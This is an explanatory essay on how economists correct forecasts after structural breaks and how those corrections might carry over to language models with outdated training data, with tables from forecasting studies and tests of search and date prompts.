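An even simpler method is to forecast that the latest value will repeat, which economists call a random walk forecast. In the worked example, its mean squared error is 1.33 whether the series has settled around 2 or around 5, not much higher than the correct model's 1. It does well here because the series returns to its average slowly. If each value were unrelated to the one before, the mean squared error would be twice the noise variance, as with intercept correction.

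Smoothed versions estimate the current average from the last few values, say four, instead of only the latest one, and let the forecast respond to the latest value's distance from that average. Averaging reduces the noise, but for some time after a shift the average still includes values from before it. As forecasters extend the averages to cover the whole sample, the forecast approaches the original model's.

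### Pooling forecasts

A forecaster can also average the forecasts of several methods. This works best when a break affects the methods differently, so that some forecasts are too high and others too low. If the models all return to the same pre-break average, they will err in the same direction, and averaging them won't help.

In the worked example, averaging the old model's forecast with the intercept-corrected one is the same as adding half of the last error to the old model's forecast. The table compares the mean squared errors after the series has settled at each average.

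| Method | Average still 2 | Average now 3 | Average now 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.00 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Last error added | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Average of last four errors added | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Latest value repeated | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Old and corrected forecasts averaged | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.81 |

Adding half the error beats adding all of it in every column of the table. Adding all of it does better only when the bias is above about 1.7, which is larger than any in the table. The methods in the third and fourth rows look even better than adding half, but they adapt more slowly, and the table leaves out the periods just after the shift.

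### How much old data to keep

Forecasters can also re-estimate the model from recent data, whereas the remedies so far adjust only its forecasts. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some data from before the break can give better forecasts than discarding all of it. The old data bias the estimates but also make them less noisy.

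Take a series that varies independently around its average with a variance of 1, and suppose that only five observations have arrived since the average moved. Their mean estimates the new average with a mean squared error of 1/5, or 0.2. Adding v older observations changes this to

(shift × v / (v + 5))² + 1 / (v + 5)

If the shift is 0.5, adding four old observations lowers the error to 0.16, while adding a hundred raises it to 0.24. If the shift is 3, adding even one old observation raises the error to 0.42. With five new observations, old data can help only if the shift is smaller than about 1.1.

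Pesaran and Timmermann prove that a forecaster should keep more data from before the break when the shift is small, when few observations have followed it, and when the series has become noisier since. These results assume that the explanatory variables are unrelated to the noise at any date, which often isn't true in economics. Forecasters also rarely know the date or size of the break.

Forecasters can hold back the most recent observations and choose the starting date for their data that would have given the best forecasts of them. They can also make a forecast from every possible starting date and average the results, which gives the latest observations the most weight because every forecast uses them. A rolling window uses only a fixed number of recent observations, while exponential weighting uses all the observations but reduces their weight by a fixed percentage for each period of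 age.

Suppose a forecaster has 100 observations, and the average moved from 2 to 5 just before the last ten. The mean of the whole sample is 2.3. Averaging the means of every window that ends at the latest observation gives about 3.0, a rolling window of 20 gives 3.5, and weights that fall by 30% with each period further back give 4.9. The last method comes closest to the new average, but it relies on so few observations that it would also follow ordinary noise.

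### British growth and unemployment

Castle and colleagues also tried many of these devices on British data from the financial crisis, when their standard models failed for GDP growth but not for unemployment. They made 14 forecasts of annual GDP growth, one for each quarter from 2008 to mid-2011. They forecast unemployment for each year from 2009 to 2014, using data from 1865 to 2008. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error size, in percentage points.

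| Method | GDP growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.65 | – |
| Autoregression, last error added | 0.98 | – |
| Vector autoregression | 2.04 | 0.90 |
| Vector autoregression, differenced | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Latest value repeated | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Latest change repeated | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Smoothed over two periods | 1.35 | 1.01 |
| Smoothed over four periods | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| All forecasts pooled | 1.16 | 1.00 |

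An autoregression forecasts a variable from its own past. For GDP, where the average growth rate had shifted, intercept correction cut the autoregression's error by 40% and its bias from 1.1 points to 0.1. The vector autoregression, which also used inflation and interest rates, had the largest error in the GDP column, but differencing made it one of the best forecasts.

Repeating the latest value helped very little with GDP. Devices that used the old models' estimates tended to beat those that didn't, so the economists conclude that the estimates were still useful. Much of what a model has learned about how a series moves can still hold after the series' average shifts.

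The four-quarter smoothed device did worse than the uncorrected autoregression. Growth fell sharply and then recovered within a few quarters, so a four-quarter average probably reacted too late to both changes.

Unemployment had no such shift in these years. Correcting the vector autoregression raised its error from 0.90 to 1.10, and so did differencing it, because the two methods are the same for one-year forecasts. The squared error rose by about half, less than the doubling in the worked example, but six forecasts are too few to measure the increase precisely. The economists repeated the test on 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift, and the robust devices forecast more accurately.

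The pooled forecast was never one of the two best, probably because it gave as much weight to the failing models as to the others. But it was reasonably accurate for both variables, which is useful to someone who doesn't know whether a break will happen.

These tests may make the corrections look better than they are. Castle and colleagues used the figures as published in 2011, not the first estimates a forecaster would have had at the time, and intercept correction depends heavily on the latest figure. The economists also warn that many past forecasts failed even though forecasters had used intercept corrections.

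### Looking for breaks or allowing for them

Instead of guarding against breaks all the time, a forecaster could switch to a new model only after a test finds one. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) tested this in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*. They checked for a break every period with a CUSUM test, which adds up forecast errors. After an alarm, they waited five periods to collect data, then gradually moved from a model fitted to the whole sample to one fitted only to data from after the alarm. They compared this with methods that always give recent data more weight.

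The first two columns below come from simulations of an autoregression whose constant either shifts once or stays fixed. The last two are averages over 94 British and 97 American economic series. Each figure is the method's root mean squared error divided by that of a model fitted to all the data, so anything below 1 is an improvement.

| Method | No shift | Largest shift tested | UK, 2000–2008 | US, 1998–2008 |
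|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for breaks | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Short rolling window | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Slowly declining weights | 1.04 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Rapidly declining weights | 1.25 | 0.58 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

Monitoring did almost no harm but helped very little. It detects small breaks poorly and large ones late, after the forecaster has already made several bad forecasts. Averaging over all windows raised errors by only 1% when there was no shift and reduced them by 10% on the British series. Eklund and colleagues consider it a good compromise, partly because it doesn't require choosing a window length.

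The benefit depends on how often breaks happen. A test on the full samples found breaks in 33 of the British series but only six of the American ones. On American data from 1975 to 1986, every method in the table did worse on average than the model fitted to all the data. Rapidly declining weights raised the error by 22%, while the other methods raised it by 4% or less. Rapidly declining weights are also the riskiest choice. On one American series from 1998 to 2008, they made the error almost 16 times as large.

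The study ends in 2008, just before the worst of the financial crisis. It also leaves out intercept correction and forecasts that repeat the latest value, so it can't show whether its preferred method would have beaten either.

### After March 2020

The pandemic produced figures extreme enough to ruin a model's estimates for years. In April 2020 the American unemployment rate rose by 10 percentage points, about a hundred times its usual monthly change. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, found that treating the data from March to May as ordinary made the predictions of a vector autoregression (VAR) explosive, even though these were only three months in more than thirty years of data.

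Their solution assumes that the relations between the variables stay the same but that the noise becomes temporarily much larger:

value = usual prediction + s × ordinary noise

Here s is 1 before the pandemic and is estimated from the data separately for March, April and May, at about 17, 70 and 20. Dividing a month's data by its s reduces that month's influence on the fit, so April counts about 1/70², or one five-thousandth, as much as a normal month.

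Deleting the three months barely changed the estimates of how the variables affect one another, but it made the forecast ranges far too narrow, because it amounted to assuming that the economy was as calm as before. Lenza and Primiceri instead assumed that the extra noise would fade, and they set the rate at 20% a month because they had no later data to estimate it from. From a value of 20 in May, s would be about 16 in June and still above 2 a year later. The 2020 paper found that deleting the months "vastly underestimates uncertainty", while the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), states only that it may do so.

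Another paper, *Pandemic Priors*, uses the data to choose how much weight to give the pandemic months. In its example, the best choice was to discount most, but not all, of the information from those months. This approach suits temporary noise. If the pandemic had permanently changed the relations between the variables, discounting the new data would have delayed the model's adjustment to the change.

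A model that fits the data well through a break can still forecast badly. In *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) fitted a simple autoregression to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020, including the lockdowns. It fitted poorly but forecast well from January 2021 to June 2022. When they added variables for the sudden falls and recoveries, the model fitted 2019 and 2020 closely, but its forecasts were much worse.

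The economists attribute this to large, unexplained shifts, which push the estimated slope toward 1. With a slope of 1, the model forecasts from the latest value instead of returning to an old average, so the simple model had accidentally become, in effect, a robust device. The added variables removed this protection. They accounted for changes in the level of GDP, but not in how each month depended on the one before. Letting the slope change at the same dates can markedly improve forecasts after this kind of break.

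### Judgement

Forecasters also adjust their models' forecasts by hand, and intercept corrections began partly as a way to do this. Their judgement can draw on information that the model has no variable for. For example, before British banks began paying interest on current accounts in 1984, someone who knew about the new legislation could have raised the forecast for money growth without waiting for a forecast error, which the other devices in this section require.

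The error that judgement adds to a forecast is harder to calculate than the error from intercept correction, because a judgement has no known error variance. Judgement can also pull a forecast back toward an old average. According to Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*, the Bank seriously underestimated how much the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine would raise British inflation. It first assumed that the spike was temporary, probably because it relied too much on people continuing to expect low inflation. If so, the Bank's mistake resembled that of a model that keeps returning to its old average, though the assumption was partly the forecasters' own.

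In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. The Bank's *Forecasting for Monetary Policy making and communication* (2024) announced the result, which contained 12 recommendations. Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* reports that Bernanke found "significant shortcomings" in the Bank's main model. It also describes the published forecast as a mixture of staff projections and the views of the committee that sets interest rates, and suggests that potentially nobody believes the result. Mixing the two also makes it hard to learn from errors, because an outsider can't tell whether the model or the judgement was wrong.

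Poor forecasts don't necessarily mean that a better method was available. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) evaluated the Bank's inflation forecasts and found that, despite large recent errors, they were still accurate compared with common benchmarks. The shock of the energy crisis would have been hard to predict with other methods too.

### Shifts after the forecast

No correction based on past errors can protect against a break that comes after the forecast is made. In the worked example, suppose the forecaster makes her forecast just before the average starts to move. The old model's forecast will be 1.5 too low on average, with a mean squared error of 3.25. Intercept correction doesn't remove this bias, because the last error came before the shift. It also adds noise, which raises the mean squared error to 4.25.

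Sprangers, Challu and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in *SynForecast* (2026). They generated monthly series of 144 observations and forecast the last 18 with three methods, Seasonal Naive, AutoETS and NHITS. They then inserted a single shift of three standard deviations into otherwise identical copies, so any increase in error had to come from the shift. Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS uses exponential smoothing, which updates its estimates after every error. NHITS is a small neural network that, in this test, used only the latest 18 months as input.

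The first row below gives each method's error without a shift, relative to a simple benchmark's. The other rows show how much the shift added to that error.

| Time of the shift | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 36 months before the forecast | +0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 6 months before | +1.14 | +0.15 | +1.39 |
| 1 month before | +1.62 | +1.44 | +1.90 |
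| 6 months after | +1.14 | +1.28 | +1.33 |

With six months of data from after the shift, AutoETS had almost fully adapted, but the other two methods had not. With only one month, none performed well. All three did badly when the shift came six months into the forecast period. The figures in the last row are lower than those in the row above mainly because about a third of the forecast months came before the shift. The neural network was the most accurate method without a shift, but its error increased the most after a recent one. The researchers work for the company that makes the software used in the test, and they used only one kind of artificial series, so the exact figures may not carry over to real data.

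To do better, a forecaster would have to predict the break itself. According to Castle and colleagues, this requires that the break is predictable, the relevant information exists and is available in time, the model already includes that information, the forecaster has a way to choose the right model, and the resulting forecasts are accurate enough to be useful. These conditions rarely all hold at once. Even after a break has begun, modelling its course is not much better than using a robust device, because the forecaster has to guess its shape from very few observations.

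A forecaster can still prepare the people who use the forecast. According to Capital Economics' *Bernanke puts the boot in, but BoE won’t project interest rates*, Bernanke advised the Bank of England to put less emphasis on its central forecast. He also recommended replacing its fan charts, which show a widening range around that forecast, with alternative scenarios. A scenario can describe what would happen if energy prices doubled, for example, without anyone predicting that they will.

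## Do these corrections work for language models?

Each of the economists' corrections has a rough counterpart for a language model. A model can start from the latest dated figure in its input instead of the one it remembers, which corresponds to differencing. It can revise related beliefs once one of them proves out of date, which corresponds to intercept correction. It can also carry a known trend forward, and it can pool its memory with search results and other models' answers. Researchers have measured fairly well how a fresh figure affects a model's forecasts, and they have some results on pooling. The case for revising related beliefs and carrying trends forward rests mostly on arithmetic and the economists' experience.

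### Forecasting a record score

Suppose someone asks a model with a January 2026 cutoff for the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026. The research group Epoch AI publishes this index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. In January the record was 155.07, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached the month before. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

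Since September 2024 the record has risen by about 14 points a year. The table compares several forecasts the model could make. Some of them use one later score that appears in the model's input.

| Method | Forecast | Too low by |
|---|---|---|
| No change since January | 155.1 | 18.9 |
| April score repeated | 161.7 | 12.3 |
| Trend of 14 points a year | 167.8 | 6.2 |
| Trend, corrected by the April score | 169.4 | 4.6 |
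| Trend, corrected by the June score | 168.3 | 5.7 |

The trend forecast adds 12.8 points for the eleven months between the releases of GPT-5.2 Pro and Fable 5.2. For 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, the same trend would have predicted 160.2. That model scored 161.7, so the trend was 1.5 points too low. Intercept correction adds those 1.5 points to the November forecast, which gives 169.4. Differencing starts from the April score and adds the trend from there, which gives the same number here too.

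Most of the improvement came from the trend, which uses no fresh information. The trend cut the error by two-thirds, while the April score alone cut it by about a third. The further gain from the correction may be luck. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159 to 165, so a miss of 1.5 is well within the measurement error. The newer June score, 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, gives a slightly worse forecast than the April one.

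The trend was already available to the model in January. A straight line through the nine record scores from September 2024 to December 2025 rises by about 13 points a year. Using the trend also makes up for thin coverage of the last months before the cutoff. If the latest record the model could recall was GPT-5's 150 from August 2025, an estimate that assumed no change would be 24 points too low. Adding the trend from August gives 167.6, almost the same as the estimate that starts from December. This works only if the model can recall both the record and its date.

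All five forecasts are too low because progress was faster than the trend. Trends can change, just as averages can. Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, when the best score began to rise almost twice as fast. Models without reasoning, which led the index until September 2024, improved by only about 6 points a year. A forecaster who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024 and added 6 points a year would have predicted 139 for December 2025, which was 16 points too low. A forecast of no change would have been 25 points too low, so using the outdated trend still reduced the error.

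The scores in this example may not all be on the same scale. GPT-5.2, a weaker version of GPT-5.2 Pro, scores 153.3 in the table of records and 155 on Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2*. That page gives 173 as the best score, though Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, confirms that Fable 5.2 was one of the top two models in November. If the November score is on a scale that runs 1.7 points higher, the trend was 4.5 points too low instead of 6.2, but the order of the methods stays the same.

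The example is also an easy case for extending a trend, because the index has risen steadily. A model that extended last year's rise in the price of eggs or the Federal Reserve's interest rate might do worse than one that assumed no change.

### Starting from the latest figure

The best evidence on fresh figures comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting ability. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. Half of the test's questions come from prediction sites such as Polymarket, where a price of 36% means traders consider an event about 36% likely. The prompt for each of these questions includes the price from ten days before the forecast is due.

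In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) asked how much of the models' success comes from seeing the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. It grades them on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores about 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
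| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |

Without the price, the baseline models did little better than someone who always answers 50%. Giving them the price improved their score in 29 of 30 runs. But they would have done even better by copying it, so on average their own adjustments made the forecasts worse. In economics too, forecasts that repeat the latest value are often hard to beat.

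Stronger systems had the same difficulty. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than they would have by copying the market price in the prompt. Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did demonstrably better. That comparison uses the price on the day the forecast was due, ten days newer than the one in the prompt, so it overstates how badly the entries used the information they had. Even so, the superforecasters' median and an AI system called Cassi came close to beating the market on that measure.

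These results support starting from the latest figure, but a market price is unusually helpful because it combines what many traders know about the future. An ordinary statistic such as last month's inflation rate only describes the past, so it could help much less. The test also concerns events whose outcome nobody knows yet, whereas a model given a product's current price only has to use it instead of the old one.

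A model that follows the latest figure also follows the noise in it. *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the claim of parity, gives the example of a forecast about the Federal Reserve. Superforecasters barely changed their estimates in response to prominent news, because the Fed had signaled nothing, and they were right. An AI system that relies on market prices, by contrast, "will move when the market moves". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, and one case can't show who is right more often. Its stronger objection is that the human forecasts are old, since superforecasters made them on a single occasion in July 2024. The institute plans to collect new ones this autumn.

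### Revising related beliefs

Intercept correction concerns a single variable, whereas a language model would have to use an error about one fact to adjust its beliefs about others. Whether it should do so depends on what the facts have in common.

A model's outdated beliefs may have a common cause, the passage of time. Suppose a model doesn't know the date and considers it equally likely that 2 months or 14 months have passed since its cutoff. If coaches last 18 months on average, the chance that a particular team has a new coach is 11% after 2 months and 54% after 14, or 32% overall. Then the model reads that one coach has left. This is about five times as likely after 14 months as after 2, so the probability that 14 months have passed rises from 50% to 84%. The chance that any other team has changed its coach rises from 32% to 47%.

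If the model knows the date, it no longer has this reason to revise its other beliefs. Learning that one coach has left is then little evidence about whether another has, unless it suggests that coaches generally leave sooner than the model assumed. Finding a single outdated belief should therefore change a model's other beliefs most when its prompt has no date.

A single cause, such as Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025, can also change many facts, so one change is evidence of others even if the model knows the date. To test whether a model uses this evidence, researchers could tell it about one merger of districts in Vietnam and check whether it becomes less confident in the old names of districts they haven't mentioned. They should also ask about districts in a country with no reform, to check that the model hasn't just become less confident about everything.

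For quantities that tend to grow, the model can also infer the direction of change. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2 at 48% on a set of chess puzzles, 23% on a set of game puzzles and 32% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The best scores on the same page are 83%, 95% and 100%. A model that remembers only the GPT-5.2 results and then learns of the 83% chess score should expect the other two records to be higher too, but it has no good way to tell how much higher. Adding the 35-point rise in chess to the other scores would give 58% and 67%, far below the actual records.

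As in economics, the danger is that a one-off event or a false report would change many beliefs instead of just one. If a satirical article convinces a model that one minister has resigned, the model shouldn't conclude that the government has fallen.

### Pooling models, memory and search

Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots, programs built around language models, answer questions about coming events. Nobody knows the outcomes yet, so the bots can't answer from memory. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. A negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals.

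| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference between the two teams is not statistically significant (p = 0.94). Individual professionals still have an edge, since they took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together. But models with access to recent information can forecast about as well as skilled people over a few months, so their errors about the present look less like an inability to reason about change.

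Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.1, and every team of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. Hindsight explains part of this, because the top ten are by definition the bots that turned out to do well. Shared mistakes, which also limit pooled economic forecasts, may explain the rest. If n forecasts each have an error variance of σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

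σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten forecasts lowers the variance by 18%, and averaging 274 lowers it by 20%. The larger team has to include many weaker members for almost no further reduction in variance.

Language models often make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. In Opper's poll, three of five models gave the year as 2024. Forecasting bots may also share a source. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and averaging forecasts like these mostly returns that price.

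A simple average could give the wrong answer when a fact has changed since training. Suppose five models with similar cutoffs each give the new holder of an office a probability of 10%, while a search result supports 95%. The average is 24%, so the group names the former holder. The change came after all five models' training data, so their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond one model's answer. A sensible pool would give more weight to newer information and count models with similar training data as little more than one source. But for the date of an event in the 1990s, training data and search results may both be good sources, so it makes sense to weight them more evenly.

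### Why past events mislead

These tournaments are slow because the organizers must wait for events to happen. Economists usually test a method on the past instead. For example, they fit a model to data up to 2004, forecast 2005, add a year, and repeat. A language model can't be tested this way, because it has already been trained on text about what happened next. Researchers call the resulting error lookahead bias.

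Memorization can distort any test of these corrections. Suppose a researcher gives a model the economic figures for May 2005, asks it to start from them, and finds that it forecasts the following year very well. The correction may have worked, or the model may have memorized the 2006 figures during training. Qian and colleagues' test of GPT-5 on financial figures showed that memorization can make a large difference.

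Published studies of economic forecasting with language models have this weakness. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a Bank of Russia working paper, cites four such studies, all of which measured accuracy on periods that the training data covered. They used these periods because new data is scarce. Statistical offices publish GDP growth once a quarter, so only about four new figures are available to test a model released a year ago. Researchers often try to get around this by telling the model not to use anything it learned after a certain date.

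Eliseev and Seleznev tested whether models obey instructions to ignore later knowledge. In one prompt, they give the date as 15 May 2005, supply American interest rates, growth and inflation at that time, and ask for the interest rate a year later. They also tell the model not to use any knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except the figures in the prompt. They then change only the stated date, to one well after the model's release. A model that obeys has the same information to use in both cases, so its forecasts over many runs should have the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the model is probably using what it knows about 2005 and 2006.

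They applied this to forecasts of interest rates, inflation and GDP growth by Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. None of the three models passed.

Reading a model's explanation doesn't settle whether it remembered the outcome. In one response, the model claimed to rely only on knowledge from before May 2002. It cited the Fed's habits in the 1990s and reasoned that a quarter-point rise at each of the next eight meetings would add about two percentage points. The Fed did exactly that, raising its rate from 3% to 5% by May 2006. A careful economist might have made the same argument in 2005, but a model that remembered the outcome could also have written it.

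Zahran and colleagues found that moving the date in a prompt by a single day can flip answers to questions that have nothing to do with time, so a failed test doesn't prove that a model is relying on memory. Comparing forecasts for two future dates would show how much of the difference comes from this general sensitivity. The Bank of Russia researchers note that passing the test wouldn't prove that a model is unbiased either.

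Their second test looks for what they call context bias. Even if a model retains nothing about outcomes after May 2005, its training data covers the months before in detail, including speeches, policy debates and market commentary. Its training data will contain far less about the months before a real forecast, which come after the data ends, so its accuracy on past forecasts will overstate its accuracy in use. In this test the researchers move the cutoff up to the real forecast date, such as May 2005, and keep it there. They again compare forecasts made under the real date with forecasts made under a future date. All three models failed, but they had also failed the first test, so the result doesn't show which of the two biases was responsible.

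The same problem affects comparisons between models. FutureSearch, which tests AI systems on past events, warns that Claude Opus 5 may have an advantage because its training data ends closer to the dates of the questions. That data covers the news of spring 2026 better than older models' data does, so Opus 5 can search more precisely even if the data includes none of the outcomes.

### Telling a model to forget

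Researchers could test corrections on decades of data if a prompt could reliably make a model answer as though its training had ended earlier. Gao, Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2025 with instructions such as "Assume you are an AI with a knowledge cutoff of December 31, 2020". They found that these instructions work better when a question asks directly about something after the stated cutoff than when that later knowledge only affects the answer indirectly.

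Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three models in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* and tried to improve the prompt. They asked the model to restate its cutoff in one sentence, then recall relevant facts from before that date, with their years, and only then answer. They also tried asking the model to think step by step. The table shows how often each model answered as if the later events were unknown. "Events" are direct questions about something that changed, and "consequences" are questions whose answers depend on a later event that the question doesn't mention.

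| Model | Questions | Basic prompt | Step by step | Both recall steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Events | 68.1% | 70.8% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Consequences | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | Events | 64.7% | 71.0% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o | Consequences | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Events | 80.7% | 77.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Consequences | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

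Even with the best prompt, the models used information from after the cutoff on 30% to 41% of the questions about consequences. Economic forecasts are mostly of this type, since a recession or a war affects many figures without being mentioned in the question. Thinking step by step halved GPT-4o's success rate on the questions about consequences. Asai and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads the model to recall related facts, some of which come from after the cutoff.

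In a separate test, Llama was asked whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. The average success rate rose from 72% with the basic prompt to 90% with both recall steps. But the correct answer under the cutoff was always "No", so any prompt that made the model more likely to answer "No" would also have raised the score.

The wording and position of an instruction affect how well it works. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" prevented more leaks of later knowledge than "Assume today is May 1, 2009". Putting the instruction before the question worked better than putting it after. More capable models did not leak less, perhaps because they remember later events better.

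A deployed model has to do the opposite and move its sense of the present forward, but the failure looks similar. In both cases, the model can repeat a date without using it to determine which knowledge applies. When van Adrichem and colleagues gave models a new year in the system prompt, the models often stated it correctly but used verbs that implied a different year.

Ding and colleagues think models need training in checking answers against a date. They gave two small Qwen models a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer, and trained them to reproduce a stronger model's critique of whether the answer relied on facts from after the cutoff. Each question came in twelve versions, which combined three cutoffs (1, 14 or 30 days before the event), two wordings, and two positions for the instruction (before or after the question). The training lowered the average rate of such leaks by 42 percentage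 points in the smaller model and 38 in the larger one, even though it included no practice in writing answers.

On questions about a single event, their measure counts any answer that matches the true outcome as a leak, so a model that correctly predicts an election from the polls scores the same as one that remembers the result. Some of the drop could therefore come from models becoming worse at forecasting or more reluctant to forecast. The researchers do score the usefulness of answers separately, which guards against rewarding models that merely refuse.

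The surest way to keep later information out of a model is to train it only on text from before a certain date. *Lüshi-1840* does this for classical Chinese, and Eliseev and Seleznev describe a series of English models, each with a different cutoff year. Researchers could use such a series to test every correction on real breaks, such as the financial crisis of 2008. However, training a new model for each year is expensive, and the existing ones are several orders of magnitude smaller than the models people use today. A correction that helps these small models might be unnecessary for a stronger one, and a correction might fail only because a small model can't follow the instruction.

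## When should a model answer, hedge or search?

When a remembered answer may be out of date, a model can give it anyway, give it with a warning, or search for a current one. Searching every time is slow, and in some tests it turned right answers into wrong ones. If every answer carries a warning, people can't tell which warnings matter. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

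### A rule for searching

A model should search when

P × L > c

where P is the chance that the remembered answer is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong answer, and c is the cost of searching. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, put the fee for OpenAI's and Anthropic's built-in search at about one cent per question. Suppose the user's few seconds of waiting are worth another four cents, so that c is 5 cents.

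The table applies the rule to three questions asked 11 months after a model's cutoff. The chances come from the constant-rate formula, with assumed average durations of 200 years for a capital city, four years for a head of government and five years for a drug guideline. These durations and the costs are illustrative.

| Question | Chance of change | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected cost of not searching | Search? |
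|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Argentina | 0.5% | $1 | 0.5 cents | No |
| Head of government | 20% | $1 | 20 cents | Yes |
| Recommended drug | 17% | $1,000 | $170 | Yes |

The model has to estimate what a mistake would cost, but a rough estimate is usually enough. It should look up the drug if a wrong answer would cost more than about 30 cents, and the capital only if one would cost more than about $10. For the head of government, the expected cost of a mistake passes 5 cents about two and a half months after the cutoff, or sooner if an election has taken place.

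A cruder rule sorts questions by whether they are time-sensitive. *Shared Doubt* (2026) used a language model to remove time-sensitive questions from a test because their reference answers might be out of date. The instructions to the model list the prime minister of Japan as time-sensitive and the capital of Argentina as not. This label is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how long ago the training data ended or how much harm a mistake would do. The instructions also count the French president's age as time-sensitive, though a model can work it out from the president's birth date and today's date if the president hasn't changed.

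P should also include the chance that the model's answer was already wrong at its cutoff. Kale asked GPT-5 mini 783 questions about facts that were fixed before its cutoff, such as who held a post in a given year. It got 52% right from memory and 85% right with search available. If a fact has a 20% chance of having changed and the model has a 10% chance of recalling it incorrectly, P is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%.

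The simple rule assumes that a search always finds the right answer. On the questions where GPT-5 mini chose to search, searching corrected 246 of 363 wrong answers (68%) but spoiled 26 of 244 right ones (11%). A fuller rule is to search when

L × (P × r − (1 − P) × s) > c

where r is the chance that a search corrects a wrong answer and s the chance that it spoils a right one. With GPT-5 mini's rates, even a free search would do more harm than good when P is below 14%. For the head of government, the benefit falls from 20 cents to just under 5, about what the search costs. Those rates come from fairly obscure questions, though, and some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses. A search for a well-known officeholder should rarely spoil a right answer.

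### Do models search when they should?

ChatGPT may have denied Maduro's capture because of a bad decision about when to search. On 5 January 2026, two days after the raid, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the center's account of the test, attributes the earlier mistake to the automated routing that decides when to search, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. *Wired* had called the mistake "expected behavior" for a model whose training data ended in September 2024. Perplexity's spokesperson gave *Wired* an explanation similar to CJR's for that company's error, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computation on it.

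The Tow Center calls the failure a "product defect" because AI companies advertise search as what keeps their products current, and users can't see or control the routing. The test was a single question, and by then the story was far more widely reported and OpenAI might have adjusted the routing. Still, the main argument is sound. ChatGPT needed to search because its cutoff was old, but that doesn't explain why it failed to search. Neither the cutoff nor the routing explains why it denied the event instead of saying it had no information.

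Larger tests suggest that models usually do search when a question is clearly about the present. In August 2026 Kale asked four models 288 questions about facts that had changed since the models' cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company, and allowed them up to two searches per question. Kale also tried a separate program that ran a Google search for every question and gave the model a summary of the top two results.

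| Model | Chose to search | Correct | Correct with the separate program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

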